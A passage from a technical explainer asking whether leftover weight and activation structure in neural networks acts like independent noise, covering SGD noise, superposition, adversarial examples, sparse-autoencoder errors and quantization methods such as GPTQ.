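since each term on the left then equals (ηc/2)H. All the weights have the same variance and no correlation with one another, even though the noise that moved them was correlated. A direction with ten times the curvature gets kicks with ten times the variance, but the valley also pulls the weights back ten times as fast.

*Anti-Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) credits this result to earlier work by Jastrzębski and co-authors. The result is the best case for presuming independence, because noise with the same variance in every direction doesn't favor the directions that the data uses.

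But zero correlation guarantees independence only if the weights are jointly Gaussian. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (2026) reports that real gradient noise is not Gaussian. The sum of many small random steps is usually closer to Gaussian than the steps themselves, but Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, point out that even Gaussian gradient noise need not produce Gaussian weights.

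### A two-weight example

Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 1 and the off-diagonal entry of H is 0.9. Raising both weights together meets a curvature of 1.9, while raising one and lowering the other meets a curvature of only 0.1. In each of these two directions, the variance of the weights is

η × (variance of the gradient noise)/(2 × curvature)

If the gradient noise is independent across weights, with variance c for each, the variance of the weights is about 0.26ηc in the steep direction and 5ηc in the flat one. The two weights therefore mostly move in opposite directions, with a correlation of −0.9, even though the noise in their gradients is independent.

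The noise raises the average loss by ½tr(HΣ), where tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. If we replaced it with independent noise of the same variance per weight, only the diagonal entries of Σ would remain. In this example, correlated noise with correlation ρ raises the loss 1 + 0.9ρ times as much as the independent replacement:

| Gradient noise covariance | Correlation of gradient noise | Correlation of weights | Loss increase relative to independent weight noise |
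|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to I | 0 | −0.90 | 0.19 |
| Proportional to H | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportional to H^1.4 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 1.48 |
| Proportional to H² | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.81 |

Zhang and colleagues report exponents of up to 1.4 for cross-entropy. Even this small departure from C = cH gives a correlation of about 0.5.

Taking the trace of both sides of HΣ + ΣH = ηC shows that the loss increase is always ¼η tr(C), which also follows from a formula in Zhu and colleagues. The increase depends only on the learning rate and the total gradient noise. The correlations determine how wrong your estimate of it would be if you measured the variance of each weight and assumed independence. Negative correlations can make noise much less harmful, and compression methods exploit this by choosing rounding errors together.

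### Flat directions

A weight starting at the minimum doesn't reach its final spread immediately. If C = cH, its variance along a direction of curvature λ after n steps is about

(ηc/2)(1 − exp(−2ηλn))

With a learning rate of 0.01, the variance of the weights along a direction with a curvature of 1 settles within a few hundred steps. Along a direction with a curvature of 0.0001, the variance reaches only 18% of its final value after 100,000 steps. Until it settles, it grows in proportion to the curvature and the number of steps. Ignashin and colleagues argue that the variance never settles along nearly flat directions. In image and language models, they saw a clear separation between directions in which the weights stay confined and directions in which they keep spreading.

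Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, had already found that flatter directions vary less. They trained a small network to read digits and tracked the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers. Apart from a steady drift in one direction, more than 90% of the variation was in about 35 directions, and the steepest of these varied most. The variance in each direction was roughly proportional to the square of the curvature, or to F^(−4), where F is the width of the valley in that direction. A physical system at constant temperature instead varies most in the flattest directions, as in the first row of the table.

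Their explanation is that each batch has its own valley, with its own lowest point, and pulls harder on the weights in directions where its valley is steep. But their theory gives an exponent of about 2 for the valley's width, half of what they measured. *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks* (2023) separately derives the relation for linear networks.

Kühn and Rosenow trace the effect to how programs draw batches. In ordinary training, each pass through the data, called an epoch, uses every example once. If the weights did not change during an epoch, the batch errors would add up to zero. The errors of two batches from the same epoch therefore have a slight negative correlation of −1/(M − 1), where M is the number of batches per epoch. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that for large datasets, this way of drawing batches leaves the noise covariance of a single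 step unchanged, so its effect appears only over many steps.

In a steep direction, the valley erases each kick long before the end of the epoch, so the later batches have little left to cancel. In a flat direction, the kicks last for many epochs and largely cancel. The change happens at a curvature of about

3/(ηM)

Above this value, the variance is the same in all directions. Below it, the variance is proportional to the curvature.

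Kühn and Rosenow tested this on an image classifier with about 137,000 weights. They trained it for 100 epochs, then recorded how the weights moved in the 5,000 steepest directions for another 20. After they subtracted a steady drift, the variance in the flatter directions grew as the curvature to the power 1.08, close to the predicted 1. They attribute the much stronger relation in Feng and Tu's results partly to the method, because choosing directions from a short recording of the weights can produce artifacts.

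The reduced variance in flat directions lowered the predicted loss increase by 62%, compared with equal variance in all 5,000 directions, but it also makes the noise correlated across weights. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, with 100 directions of curvature 1 and 9,900 of curvature 0.01, and the variance is reduced only in directions with curvature below 0.1. The flat directions then have a tenth of the variance of the steep ones. If every weight has the same variance and the same curvature, this noise raises the loss about five times as much as independent noise with the same variance per weight.

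This cancellation may matter less for language models, which are often trained on most of their text only once. The errors in successive batches are then close to independent when measured against all the text the model could have been trained on. The weights would still have too little time to settle along the flattest directions.

### Momentum and Adam

Developers often add momentum, which carries over a fraction β of each step to the next. In Kühn and Rosenow's formulas, this has nearly the same effect on the variance as dividing the learning rate by 1 − β. With β = 0.9, the variance in steep directions is ten times as large, but still the same in every steep direction if C = cH.

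Adam divides each weight's step by the typical size s_i of its recent gradients. If these sizes hardly change and C = cH, the same derivation shows that the weights are still uncorrelated and that weight i has variance ηc/(2s_i), so weights with smaller gradients are noisier.

Faster rescaling can break the cancellation. SignSGD, a simplified relative of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in the setting it studies, the gradient noise follows the curvature up to constant factors. But taking signs weakens the correlation of the noise, from 0.90 to 0.71 in the two-weight example with C = cH and strong Gaussian noise. The pull toward the minimum keeps its original shape, so the weights end up with a correlation of about −0.52.

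Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix so that its singular values are roughly equal. Each weight's step then depends on the gradients of the other weights in the matrix, so the cancellation may not hold for individual weights. *Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* tested the method with real gradient noise from six matrices of a transformer with frozen weights, and found that the rescaling added some accumulated noise and that momentum removed only part of it.

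### Noise with an average of zero can cause a drift

Noise can also move the weights systematically. Suppose a network has two weights in consecutive layers, a and b, and its output is ab. The target is 1, but at every step we randomly add or subtract 0.5. Without this label noise, any weights with ab = 1 would stay where they are. With it, an error e produces the step

a_new = a − ηeb and b_new = b − ηea

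Multiplying this out shows that

a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²e²)(a² − b²)

The difference between the squares therefore shrinks at every step, whatever the sign of the error, so noise that averages zero still brings the weights in the two layers closer in size. With η = 0.1 and starting weights of 2 and 0.5, more than 90% of the difference is gone after 1,000 steps, and both weights are close to 1.

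*Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (2019) describes a similar drift in deep networks that already fit their training data. In directions that affect the training outputs, the weights fluctuate randomly with a spread proportional to √η. In the other directions, nothing pulls them back, and label noise causes a slow, systematic drift. *Doubly Stochastic Models* (2023) finds that the strength of this effect is proportional to the network's average squared gradient norm. In the example, this squared norm is a² + b², which is lowest on the curve ab = 1 when the two weights are equal.

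A similar drift may occur in language models, though their loss and optimizer are different. Developers rarely add noise to labels on purpose, but a language model's errors don't vanish either, because the same text can continue in several ways.

The noise can leave a mark even where it has vanished. Wu and colleagues prove for squared error that SGD can remain stable at a minimum that fits every example only if the Frobenius norm of H is at most

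(1/η)√(B/μ)

where μ measures how well the noise follows the curvature. With η = 0.1, B = 64 and μ = 1, the limit is 80. SGD leaves sharper minima, so the noise helps choose the final weights even though it is zero once they fit the data.

### How much noise is left in a finished model?

Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which removes much of the noise in steep directions. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 for 100,000 steps and then falls steadily to zero over another 20,000. If batches are independent and C = cH throughout, the variance in each direction, as a share of ηc/2 at the original learning rate, is:

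| Curvature | Before the learning rate falls | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.001 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.0001 | 18% | 19% |
| 0.00001 | 2% | 2% |

The steepest directions lose nearly all their noise, and the flattest never had much, so most of the remaining noise is in directions of intermediate steepness. Since the variance now differs between directions, the noise is generally correlated across weights, even though C was exactly proportional to H. The remaining noise has little effect on the training loss, but a direction that is flat on the training data can be steep on unusual inputs.

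So the jitter around a minimum is probably a small part of a finished model's residual. Noise built up in flat directions could be a much larger part, especially with AdamW. If batch noise dominates each step, as the earlier random-walk example assumes, it accounts for most of the weights' variance after a long run. In directions where only weight decay pulls the weights back, lowering the learning rate removes this noise slowly. With the settings of that example, lowering the rate steadily to zero over the last 20,000 steps would remove only about a quarter of the variance.

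This estimate is rough because the detailed measurements of weight movements come from small networks. Useful structure can also lie in the same flat directions as the noise. When Kühn and Rosenow removed the part of their classifier's weights along the 5,000 steepest directions, its accuracy fell from 63% to 44%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing. The remaining 132,000 or so flatter directions therefore contained much of what the network had learned.

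## Is the interference between features random or arranged?

The interference between features is partly arranged, and correlations in the training data help determine how. The average size of the interference is often close to what random directions would produce, so treating it as independent noise can work on ordinary inputs. But training mainly suppresses the interference that occurs often in the data, so unusual inputs can produce much more of it.

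A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A layer with d neurons has room for only d perpendicular directions. Networks seem to represent many more features than that, so some of the directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When two features' directions overlap, activating one changes the measured value of the other. An explanation that covers only the intended connections between features leaves these side effects in the residual.

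### Random directions

Let v_i be the direction of feature i, with length 1, and let a_i be the feature's value on some input. The layer's activations are the sum of all the a_i v_i. To read feature j, a later neuron multiplies the activations by v_j, which gives

a_j + Σ a_i (v_i·v_j), where the sum runs over the other features

The sum is the interference. If the directions are random, each overlap v_i·v_j averages 0 and is typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 1,000, an active feature with a value of 1 changes the reading of another feature by about 0.03. If k other features are active and their overlaps are independent, the interference is about √(k/d), which is 0.1 for 10 active features and 0.32 for 100.

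Suppose the layer represents 10,000 features, and a later neuron treats a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5. With 10 features active, that threshold is five standard deviations above zero, so false positives almost never happen. With 40 active, it is only 2.5 standard deviations above zero, and about 60 absent features would register as present.

Training can't reduce the total interference by much. A result called the Welch bound shows that the average squared overlap between N directions of length 1 is at least

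(N − d)/(d(N − 1))

compared with 1/d for random directions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the best possible arrangement has an average of 0.0009 instead of 0.001. But training can still affect which features overlap, and whether each overlap is positive or negative.

### What small networks learn

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x into fewer dimensions and then recover it. The output is

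x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where the columns of W are the feature directions and b contains a constant, called a bias, for each feature. Each feature was zero on most inputs.

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. If the features are rarely active, the network gives them opposite directions, 1 and −1. When the first feature has a value of 1, the reading for the second is −1, which the ReLU turns into the correct answer, 0. The interference causes errors only when both features are active, because they then cancel. If each is independently active on 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that without the ReLU, any linear readout of the two features would leave at least half of each one's variance unexplained.

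In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found features arranged in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity. Some features formed triangles or tetrahedra, which use more dimensions per feature than opposite pairs, and sparser features formed pentagons, which use fewer. In a pentagon, each feature has an overlap of 0.31 with each of its two neighbors and −0.81 with each of the other two. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a bias of −0.31 would remove the interference from one neighbor. If both neighbors are active, their interference adds up to 0.62, and half of that remains after the bias.

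Random directions would not produce such regular overlaps. Elhage and colleagues caution that the shapes may be partly a quirk of their toy model, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found a looser kind of order in similar networks with 1,000 features and up to 100 dimensions. The average squared overlap among the best-represented features was close to the Welch bound. When all the features were about equally common, the overlaps varied much less in size than those of random vectors.

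Rare features had larger overlaps, apparently because training had fitted them into the remaining space. Estimating the overlap as 1/√d for every pair would therefore understate the interference between rare features.

### Common and rare combinations

The training loss is an average over the training data, so interference among features affects it in proportion to how often those features occur together. Take two features that are each active on 1% of inputs. Interference between them affects one input in 100 if they always occur together, but only one in 10,000 if they are independent, so the training pressure to remove it is a hundredth as strong. Five such independent features occur together once in 10 billion inputs, so a billion training examples would probably not include one case.

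Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of correlations between features with two sets of 10 features in 10 dimensions. The features in each set always occurred together. Training made the directions within each set nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlaps were between the two sets.

Suppose the directions within each set are exactly perpendicular. Each set then fills all 10 dimensions, so the squared overlaps between any feature in the first set and the 10 features in the second add up to exactly 1. Take a feature for which all 10 of these overlaps are about 0.32 in size. If five other features are active with a value of 1, the interference before any bias or ReLU is:

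| Other active features | Interference |
|---|---|
| Five from the same set | 0 |
| Estimate that treats all 19 other features alike | 0.51 |
| Five from the other set, with random signs | 0.71 |
| Five from the other set, all with positive overlaps | 1.58 |

Testing the network only on inputs that contain one set at a time would reveal no interference, but an input that mixed the two sets could produce a false reading larger than the value of a real feature.

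Training can also arrange features that never occur together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) used two sets of 100 features, and each input activated two features from the same set. Overlaps between features in different sets varied more than overlaps within a set, and some were very large and negative. The ReLU makes these negative overlaps harmless on the training data, but they could hide a feature if an input contained features from both sets.

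### When interference helps

Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features ended up side by side, with positive overlaps, when there wasn't enough room for them to be perpendicular. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of interference can be useful.

If two words always appear together, and the network gives them the same direction with a length of √0.5, then each word's squared length is 0.5 and so is their overlap. When both words are present, each one's reading is 0.5 from itself plus 0.5 from the other, so half of the correct reading of 1 comes from interference. Removing the overlap as noise would halve both readings.

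Prieto and colleagues tested this on real word statistics. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text and trained networks to compress these lists. With only 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but strengthened again when they added weight decay.

Weight decay favors sharing because it penalizes large weights. A network that stores 10,000 words separately and relies on the ReLU to remove the interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each word, so its squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network that stores only the 200 strongest patterns of co-occurrence needs a total of 200, but it loses whatever those patterns don't capture.

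In one of these networks, the months formed a circle, and "Christmas" pointed in nearly the same direction as "December". The presence of "December" therefore helped the network recover "Christmas". If all 12 months were present, their effects on "Christmas" canceled.

*Spectral Superposition* (2026) calls this kind of overlap structural interference because the features share dimensions for a reason found in the data. It contrasts this with incidental interference. Of the two, only incidental interference is a good candidate for independent noise.

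### Are interference weights noise?

Overlaps also create extra connections between features in different layers. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights and describe them as "essentially noise".

The basic toy model stores 100 features in 20 dimensions and is trained to output each feature unchanged. An ideal network would have only 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. The trained network also has 9,900 connections between different features.

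When two networks were trained from different random seeds and stopped early, the interference weights in one were independent of those in the other, while the real connections were positive in both. With full training, the real connections agreed perfectly. The interference weights still didn't agree, but they became more structured.

Overlaps between features can be independent across seeds and still depend on one another within each network. Suppose two networks both arrange 100 features in opposite pairs, but the pairings differ. Knowing the overlaps in one network would barely help predict those in the other, yet in both networks every overlap would be exactly 0 or −1.

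Olah and colleagues consider two ways to tell interference weights from real ones, which are to compare the observed weights with ideal weights, or to delete each connection and see whether the loss rises. These methods can disagree. In Prieto and colleagues' networks, the ideal connection from "December" to "Christmas" is zero, since each word should reproduce only itself, so the observed connection would be interference by the first method. But deleting it would probably raise the loss, which would make it real by the second.

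Both methods take too much computation for large models. Two layers with 10 million features each would have 100 trillion connections to test. The researchers tried clues that take less computation, such as a connection's size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. Size alone is unreliable, because in a more realistic toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, many real connections were no larger than the interference weights. The clues looked more promising when the researchers judged them by how much of the loss the selected connections accounted for, rather than by how many real connections they found.

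Olah and colleagues describe all their claims as low-confidence. They think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying what a network is built to do, but they are not fully convinced. They acknowledge that the loss may slightly favor some interference weights, because real features often respond to more than one thing.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give the wrong answer. Interference is one explanation of why this works, because small changes to many features can add up to a large change in one.

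Random directions are enough for this to happen. Take the layer with 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and suppose an attacker can change the feature values by a total length of ε, meaning that the squares of the changes add up to ε². A random change of this size typically shifts the reading of a given feature by about 0.03ε. If the attacker instead changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with the target, the shift is

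ε √(1 + N/d) ≈ 3.3ε

This shift is 100 times as large as the random one, and more than three times the largest shift an attacker could cause if all the features were perpendicular. The overlaps are equally random in both cases, but the attacker chooses the input based on them.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a small linear classifier in this way and compared it with attacks found by a standard search program. The cosine similarity was 0.92 to 0.97. When the classifier had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

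Correlations in the data also made different networks vulnerable to the same attacks. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different seeds arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. With strong correlations across all the classes, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of the attacks transferred.

The same team trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. With 100 classes in 20 dimensions, overlaps between class directions averaged 0.16 in size, close to the 0.18 expected for random directions. But the pattern of overlaps was very similar from seed to seed, with a correlation of 0.89. Much of the pattern came from the images, as classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have similar directions. Someone who saw only a histogram of the overlaps' sizes could think the directions were random.

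These overlaps also predicted the side effects of attacks. For example, an attack that changed the network's classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". In classifiers with 10 classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to a narrow layer because it reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used.

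Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Networks whose features were arranged in opposite pairs were an exception, so the pattern of overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount. They also trained networks on adversarial examples, which makes rare combinations of features common during training. These networks represented fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison the average interference was half that of an ordinary network.

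Stevinson and colleagues' evidence from a full-sized image classifier is indirect, because nobody can yet measure the classifier's superposition directly. They also say that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, so other causes may dominate in some networks.

### Evidence from language models

Language models have more tokens to represent than dimensions. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has more than 128,000 tokens but only 4,096 dimensions. Its last layer contains one direction for each token, so researchers can measure how much these directions overlap without first discovering the features.

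Liu and colleagues did this for four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights. The average squared overlap fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, though the data were too noisy to fit a line. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as d^(−0.91), so doubling the width would cut it by almost half. They conclude that interference is an important reason larger models perform better.

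Liu and colleagues' result is what random directions would give, but an orderly arrangement could have almost the same average squared overlap. For 128,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions, the Welch bound, which is the lowest possible average, is only about 3% below the random one. The average therefore can't be used to tell whether the interference is independent. Liu and colleagues expect some dependence on the data. For example, "cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", so training should move their directions closer together.

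Other evidence points to a mixture of order and randomness. Earlier researchers found that related features in language models form clusters and that the months form a circle, as in Prieto and colleagues' word networks. This suggests a common cause, although Prieto and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism only in the smaller networks. As evidence of randomness, Olah and colleagues cite a comparison of two one-layer language models, in which the connections from features to output tokens looked much like those in the undertrained toy networks, where the interference differed from seed to seed.

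Researchers don't know the true features in the middle layers of a language model, so they have to estimate them. They often use sparse autoencoders, whose own errors add to the leftover noise.

### When is independence a fair approximation?

Write g_i for the overlap between feature i and the feature being read, and C_ik for the covariance between the values of features i and k. The variance of the interference is

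Σ g_i² C_ii + Σ g_i g_k C_ik, where the second sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ k

Assuming independence means dropping the second sum. This is exact if the features are uncorrelated, even when their directions form a regular pattern. It can also be a decent approximation for correlated features if their directions are random, because the products g_i g_k are then positive about as often as negative.

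For example, suppose 100 features have equal variances, overlaps of about 0.03 in size and a correlation of 0.1 between every pair. With random directions, the second sum is typically about 14% as large as the first. If all 100 overlaps are positive, the second sum is 9.9 times as large as the first, and the typical interference is 3.3 times what it would be under independence.

The independence assumption is most reasonable for features that are rare and only weakly correlated, on inputs similar to the training data. It is less safe for related features, especially in networks with narrow layers or strong weight decay, where training may have aligned the overlaps with the correlations. Someone who knows the features can correct for this by measuring C and keeping the second sum.

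Covariances measured on ordinary data don't apply to new combinations of features. The overlaps between features still apply, so they can give a reasonable estimate of the interference for a combination picked at random. But if someone has searched for an input that makes the network fail, the feature values depend on the overlaps, and neither the usual covariances nor the presumption of independence limits how far the interference can add up.

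## What happens when the leftover is replaced by fresh random noise?

A network often keeps working when random noise replaces part of it, but the outcome depends heavily on which properties of the original the noise shares. Replacement is the most direct test of the presumption of independence. If the leftover weights act like independent noise, fresh independent noise with the same simple statistics should have about the same effect.

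### How the test works

Researchers can test the residual by measuring a few simple statistics, such as its average and typical size, and drawing many random matrices with the same statistics. They then add each matrix to the explained part of the weights and compare the resulting network's behavior with the original's. The residual passes if the original network looks like a typical member of this group. With 100 random versions, for example, it fails if the original's loss is the highest or lowest of the group, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time.

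The result can depend on which statistics of the leftover the fresh noise matches. Suppose a neuron receives 10,000 activations with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Its leftover weights have an average of 0.001, a standard deviation of 0.01, and a correlation of 0.06 with the activations. The leftover then adds 8 to the neuron's total, with 5 coming from the average weight and 3 from the correlation.

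| What replaces the leftover weights | Contribution to the neuron |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original weights) | 8 |
| Zeros | 0 |
| Random weights of the same typical size, averaging zero | 0 ± 0.7 |
| The same weights in a random order | 5 ± 0.5 |

Someone who matched only the size of the weights would attribute the whole 8 to hidden dependence, although a tiny shift in the average explains most of it. Shuffling the weights preserves their histogram exactly, so it isolates the 3 that comes from alignment with the activations. Matching the correlation of 0.06 as well would be a mistake, because the noise would then pass the test by reproducing the dependence that the test is supposed to find.

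A pass means the network's behavior on the tested inputs doesn't noticeably depend on anything in the leftover beyond the matched statistics. The leftover could still contain correlations that matter only on other inputs, or large effects that happen to cancel.

A failure means the leftover is linked to something, but it need not contain anything learned. For example, replacing the frozen random weights in Staats and colleagues' classifier with fresh random values would probably ruin it, even though the old values were independent of the data.

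### Worst cases and independent draws in a small transformer

Gross and colleagues trained transformers to find the largest number in a sequence, and their results show how much the type of replacement matters. Part of each attention score depends on a number's position, which is irrelevant to the task. When they set this part to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

A proof can't use zero, because it has to allow for the worst case. In one example, multiplying the leftovers of four matrices together produced differences of at most about 1.8 between attention scores, while a worst-case bound calculated from the separate matrices was about 97.

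Accounting for a single dependence between two error terms can tighten the guarantee a lot. Suppose the two terms depend on the same number in the sequence. A crude proof finds the worst value of each term separately, so it may assume that this number is 5 in one term and 60 in the other. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the average of one term into the other before finding the worst case. For transformers that read ten numbers, this raised one guarantee from 53.9% to 67.4%.

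Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, used independent draws instead of worst cases. Wu's transformer has the same design and reads ten different numbers from 1 to 64. For each possible largest number, the estimate has four steps:

1. Calculate from the weights how the attention scores vary over random inputs.
2. Convert the scores into shares of attention, treating the scores of different numbers as independent.
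3. Multiply each number's share of attention by its effect on the output, treating the two as independent, and add up the results.
4. Convert the totals into the average probability that the transformer gives to the correct answer.

Wu represents each distribution by ten values, which are the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. The whole calculation takes about three seconds. Running a transformer of this size on every possible input would take about 2^86 operations.

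The true average probability was 0.99990, and Wu's estimate was 0.99992. Gross and colleagues trained ten-number transformers with an average accuracy of 99.88%, but two of their proof strategies guaranteed only 91.4% and 67.4%. The models are different, and accuracy is a slightly different measure from average probability, but these differences are far too small to explain the gap. According to the Alignment Research Center, Wu's estimate very roughly follows the same analysis as the proof that guarantees 91.4%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from estimating the error terms rather than bounding them.

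An almost perfect transformer is an easy target, however. A guess of exactly 1 would also have been wrong by only 0.0001.

Wu made the test harder by adding independent random noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 100 noisy copies, the estimate was on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Because the added noise was independent, correlations within it can't explain this error. One likely cause is that the same input number determines both its share of attention and its effect on the output. Another is the coarse ten-value summary, since using more values consistently lowered the estimate.

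Wu's result is also weaker evidence about the weights than it may seem. The estimate tests whether quantities calculated from the weights vary independently as the input changes. In effect, it takes a number's share of attention from one random input and that number's effect on the output from another. It uses every weight, so it doesn't test whether noise could replace any of them.

An accurate estimate isn't necessarily a complete explanation. In surprise accounting, the budget for this transformer is roughly its number of weights, about 8,500. Wu hadn't done the full accounting but strongly suspected that the argument exceeds this budget.

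### The errors of sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The approximation error is another kind of leftover, but in activations rather than weights.

*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes Wes Gurnee's 2024 finding that this leftover, the SAE error, is "pathological" because it harms a model's predictions more than a random error of equal size. Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small, an early language model, with either the SAE's version or a random point at the same distance from the original. In the model's main stream of activations, the SAE's version changed the predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did. For the outputs of attention layers, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

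Gurnee also checked some simple explanations for the gap. SAEs tend to make activations slightly too short, but this didn't account for it. The gap also remained when he replaced the activations at only one position in a text, so it doesn't depend on errors at many positions reinforcing each other.

But random points at the same distance match the SAE's errors only in length. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, and the model's predictions are much more sensitive to some directions than others. Suppose only 50 dimensions affect the predictions. A random error has about 6.5% of its squared length in those 50. For small errors, the harm grows with the squared length in those dimensions, so if the SAE's errors have 20% there, they do about three times as much harm, even if they are otherwise completely random.

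Later in 2024, Daniel Lee and Stefan Heimersheim repeated the comparison with a better baseline that accounts for how real activations vary. The SAE's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. So Gurnee's result shows that the errors aren't just noise that is equally strong in every direction, but it doesn't show that they have any structure beyond their covariance.

A different kind of test does show dependence. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the SAE's error vector, and more than 90% of its length, from the original activation. This would be impossible if the error were fresh random noise. Larger SAEs also have high error on mostly the same pieces of text as smaller ones, so the errors aren't independent across SAEs.

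Predictable errors can have a trivial cause, though. If an SAE returned 90% of every activation, its errors would be perfectly predictable, and dividing its output by 0.9 would correct them. The paper suggests that the half of the error that a linear formula can't predict may be fundamentally different, and may include errors that the SAE introduces. Studying those errors would teach us something about the SAE but little about the network. The predictable half is a better place to look for features that the SAE hasn't learned yet.

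### Rounding errors that cancel

Developers often round a trained network's weights to save memory. With 4 bits per weight, for example, each weight can take only 16 values. The rounding errors are a useful model of leftover noise because researchers can choose them separately or together and compare how much each method harms the network's performance.

If two weights of 0.4 always receive the same activation, rounding each to the nearest whole number gives 0 + 0, so their sum is off by 0.8. Rounding one up and the other down gives 1 + 0, which is off by only 0.2, even though the weight rounded up now has an error of 0.6 instead of 0.4.

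With 10,000 such weights, rounding each one to the nearest value typically gives a total error of about 29 steps, where a step is the distance between neighboring values. Reversing the direction of one rounding changes the total by one step, so reversing about 29 of the 10,000 brings the total error below half a step. If the errors cancel completely, their average correlation is only about −0.0001.

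Real activations vary in many directions, so the errors have to cancel in all the important directions at once. AdaRound (Nagel et al., 2020) runs a small set of example inputs through the network, then uses gradient descent to decide whether to round each weight up or down. It minimizes the error in the layer's output instead of the error in each weight.

They first rounded only the first layer of ResNet18, an image classifier, to 4 bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value reduced accuracy from about 70% to 52%. They then rounded each weight up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. Over 100 tries, accuracy averaged 52%, and the best try reached 63%. Rounding every weight up reduced accuracy to 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Errors from rounding up are typically twice as large as errors from rounding to the nearest value, and they all have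 the same sign, so they don't cancel.

The difference is larger when every layer has 4-bit weights. Rounding to the nearest value left ResNet18 with an accuracy of about 24%, while AdaRound kept it at about 69%.

GPTQ, which Elias Frantar and co-authors published in 2022, uses a faster method for large language models. It rounds the weights one after another, and after each rounding it adjusts the weights that are still unrounded to compensate for the error. The adjustments depend on how the layer's inputs vary together. The researchers tested it on OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

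| Weights of OPT-175B | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Original | 8.3 |
| 4 bits, each rounded to the nearest value | 10.5 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 8.4 |
| 3 bits, each rounded to the nearest value | about 7,300 |
| 3 bits, GPTQ | 8.7 |

Newer methods build on the same idea. For example, QuaRot (2024) rotates the weights and activations to spread out unusually large values, then uses GPTQ to choose the rounded weights.

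Replacing GPTQ's errors with independent errors of the same size would probably make the 3-bit model produce nonsense.

This shows how much optimization can gain from small correlations, but not that SGD creates them. AdaRound and GPTQ are designed to find errors that cancel, using measurements of the layer's inputs. SGD only lowers the loss on one batch after another. In the earlier two-weight example, the correlations it left could make the noise either more or less harmful.

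### Removing parts at random or in the worst combination

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into many simple parts and tries to find which of them each input needs. The parts an input doesn't need are its leftover. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a 2025 method called stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD).

SPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts. A second network learns to predict how important each part is for a given input. During training, SPD multiplies every unimportant part by a random number between 0 and 1, and penalizes any resulting change in the original network's output. In a test on a toy network with five features in two dimensions, SPD started with 20 parts, found one for each feature, and shrank the other 15 to almost nothing.

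This replacement is milder than fresh noise because each part keeps its direction and only its strength becomes random. The test therefore breaks the balance between parts but not each part's alignment with its inputs.

Random strengths can still expose mistakes that deletion would miss. If one part adds 10 to the output and another subtracts 10, deleting both changes nothing, so both would look unnecessary. With random strengths, the two no longer cancel, and the output typically changes by about 4.

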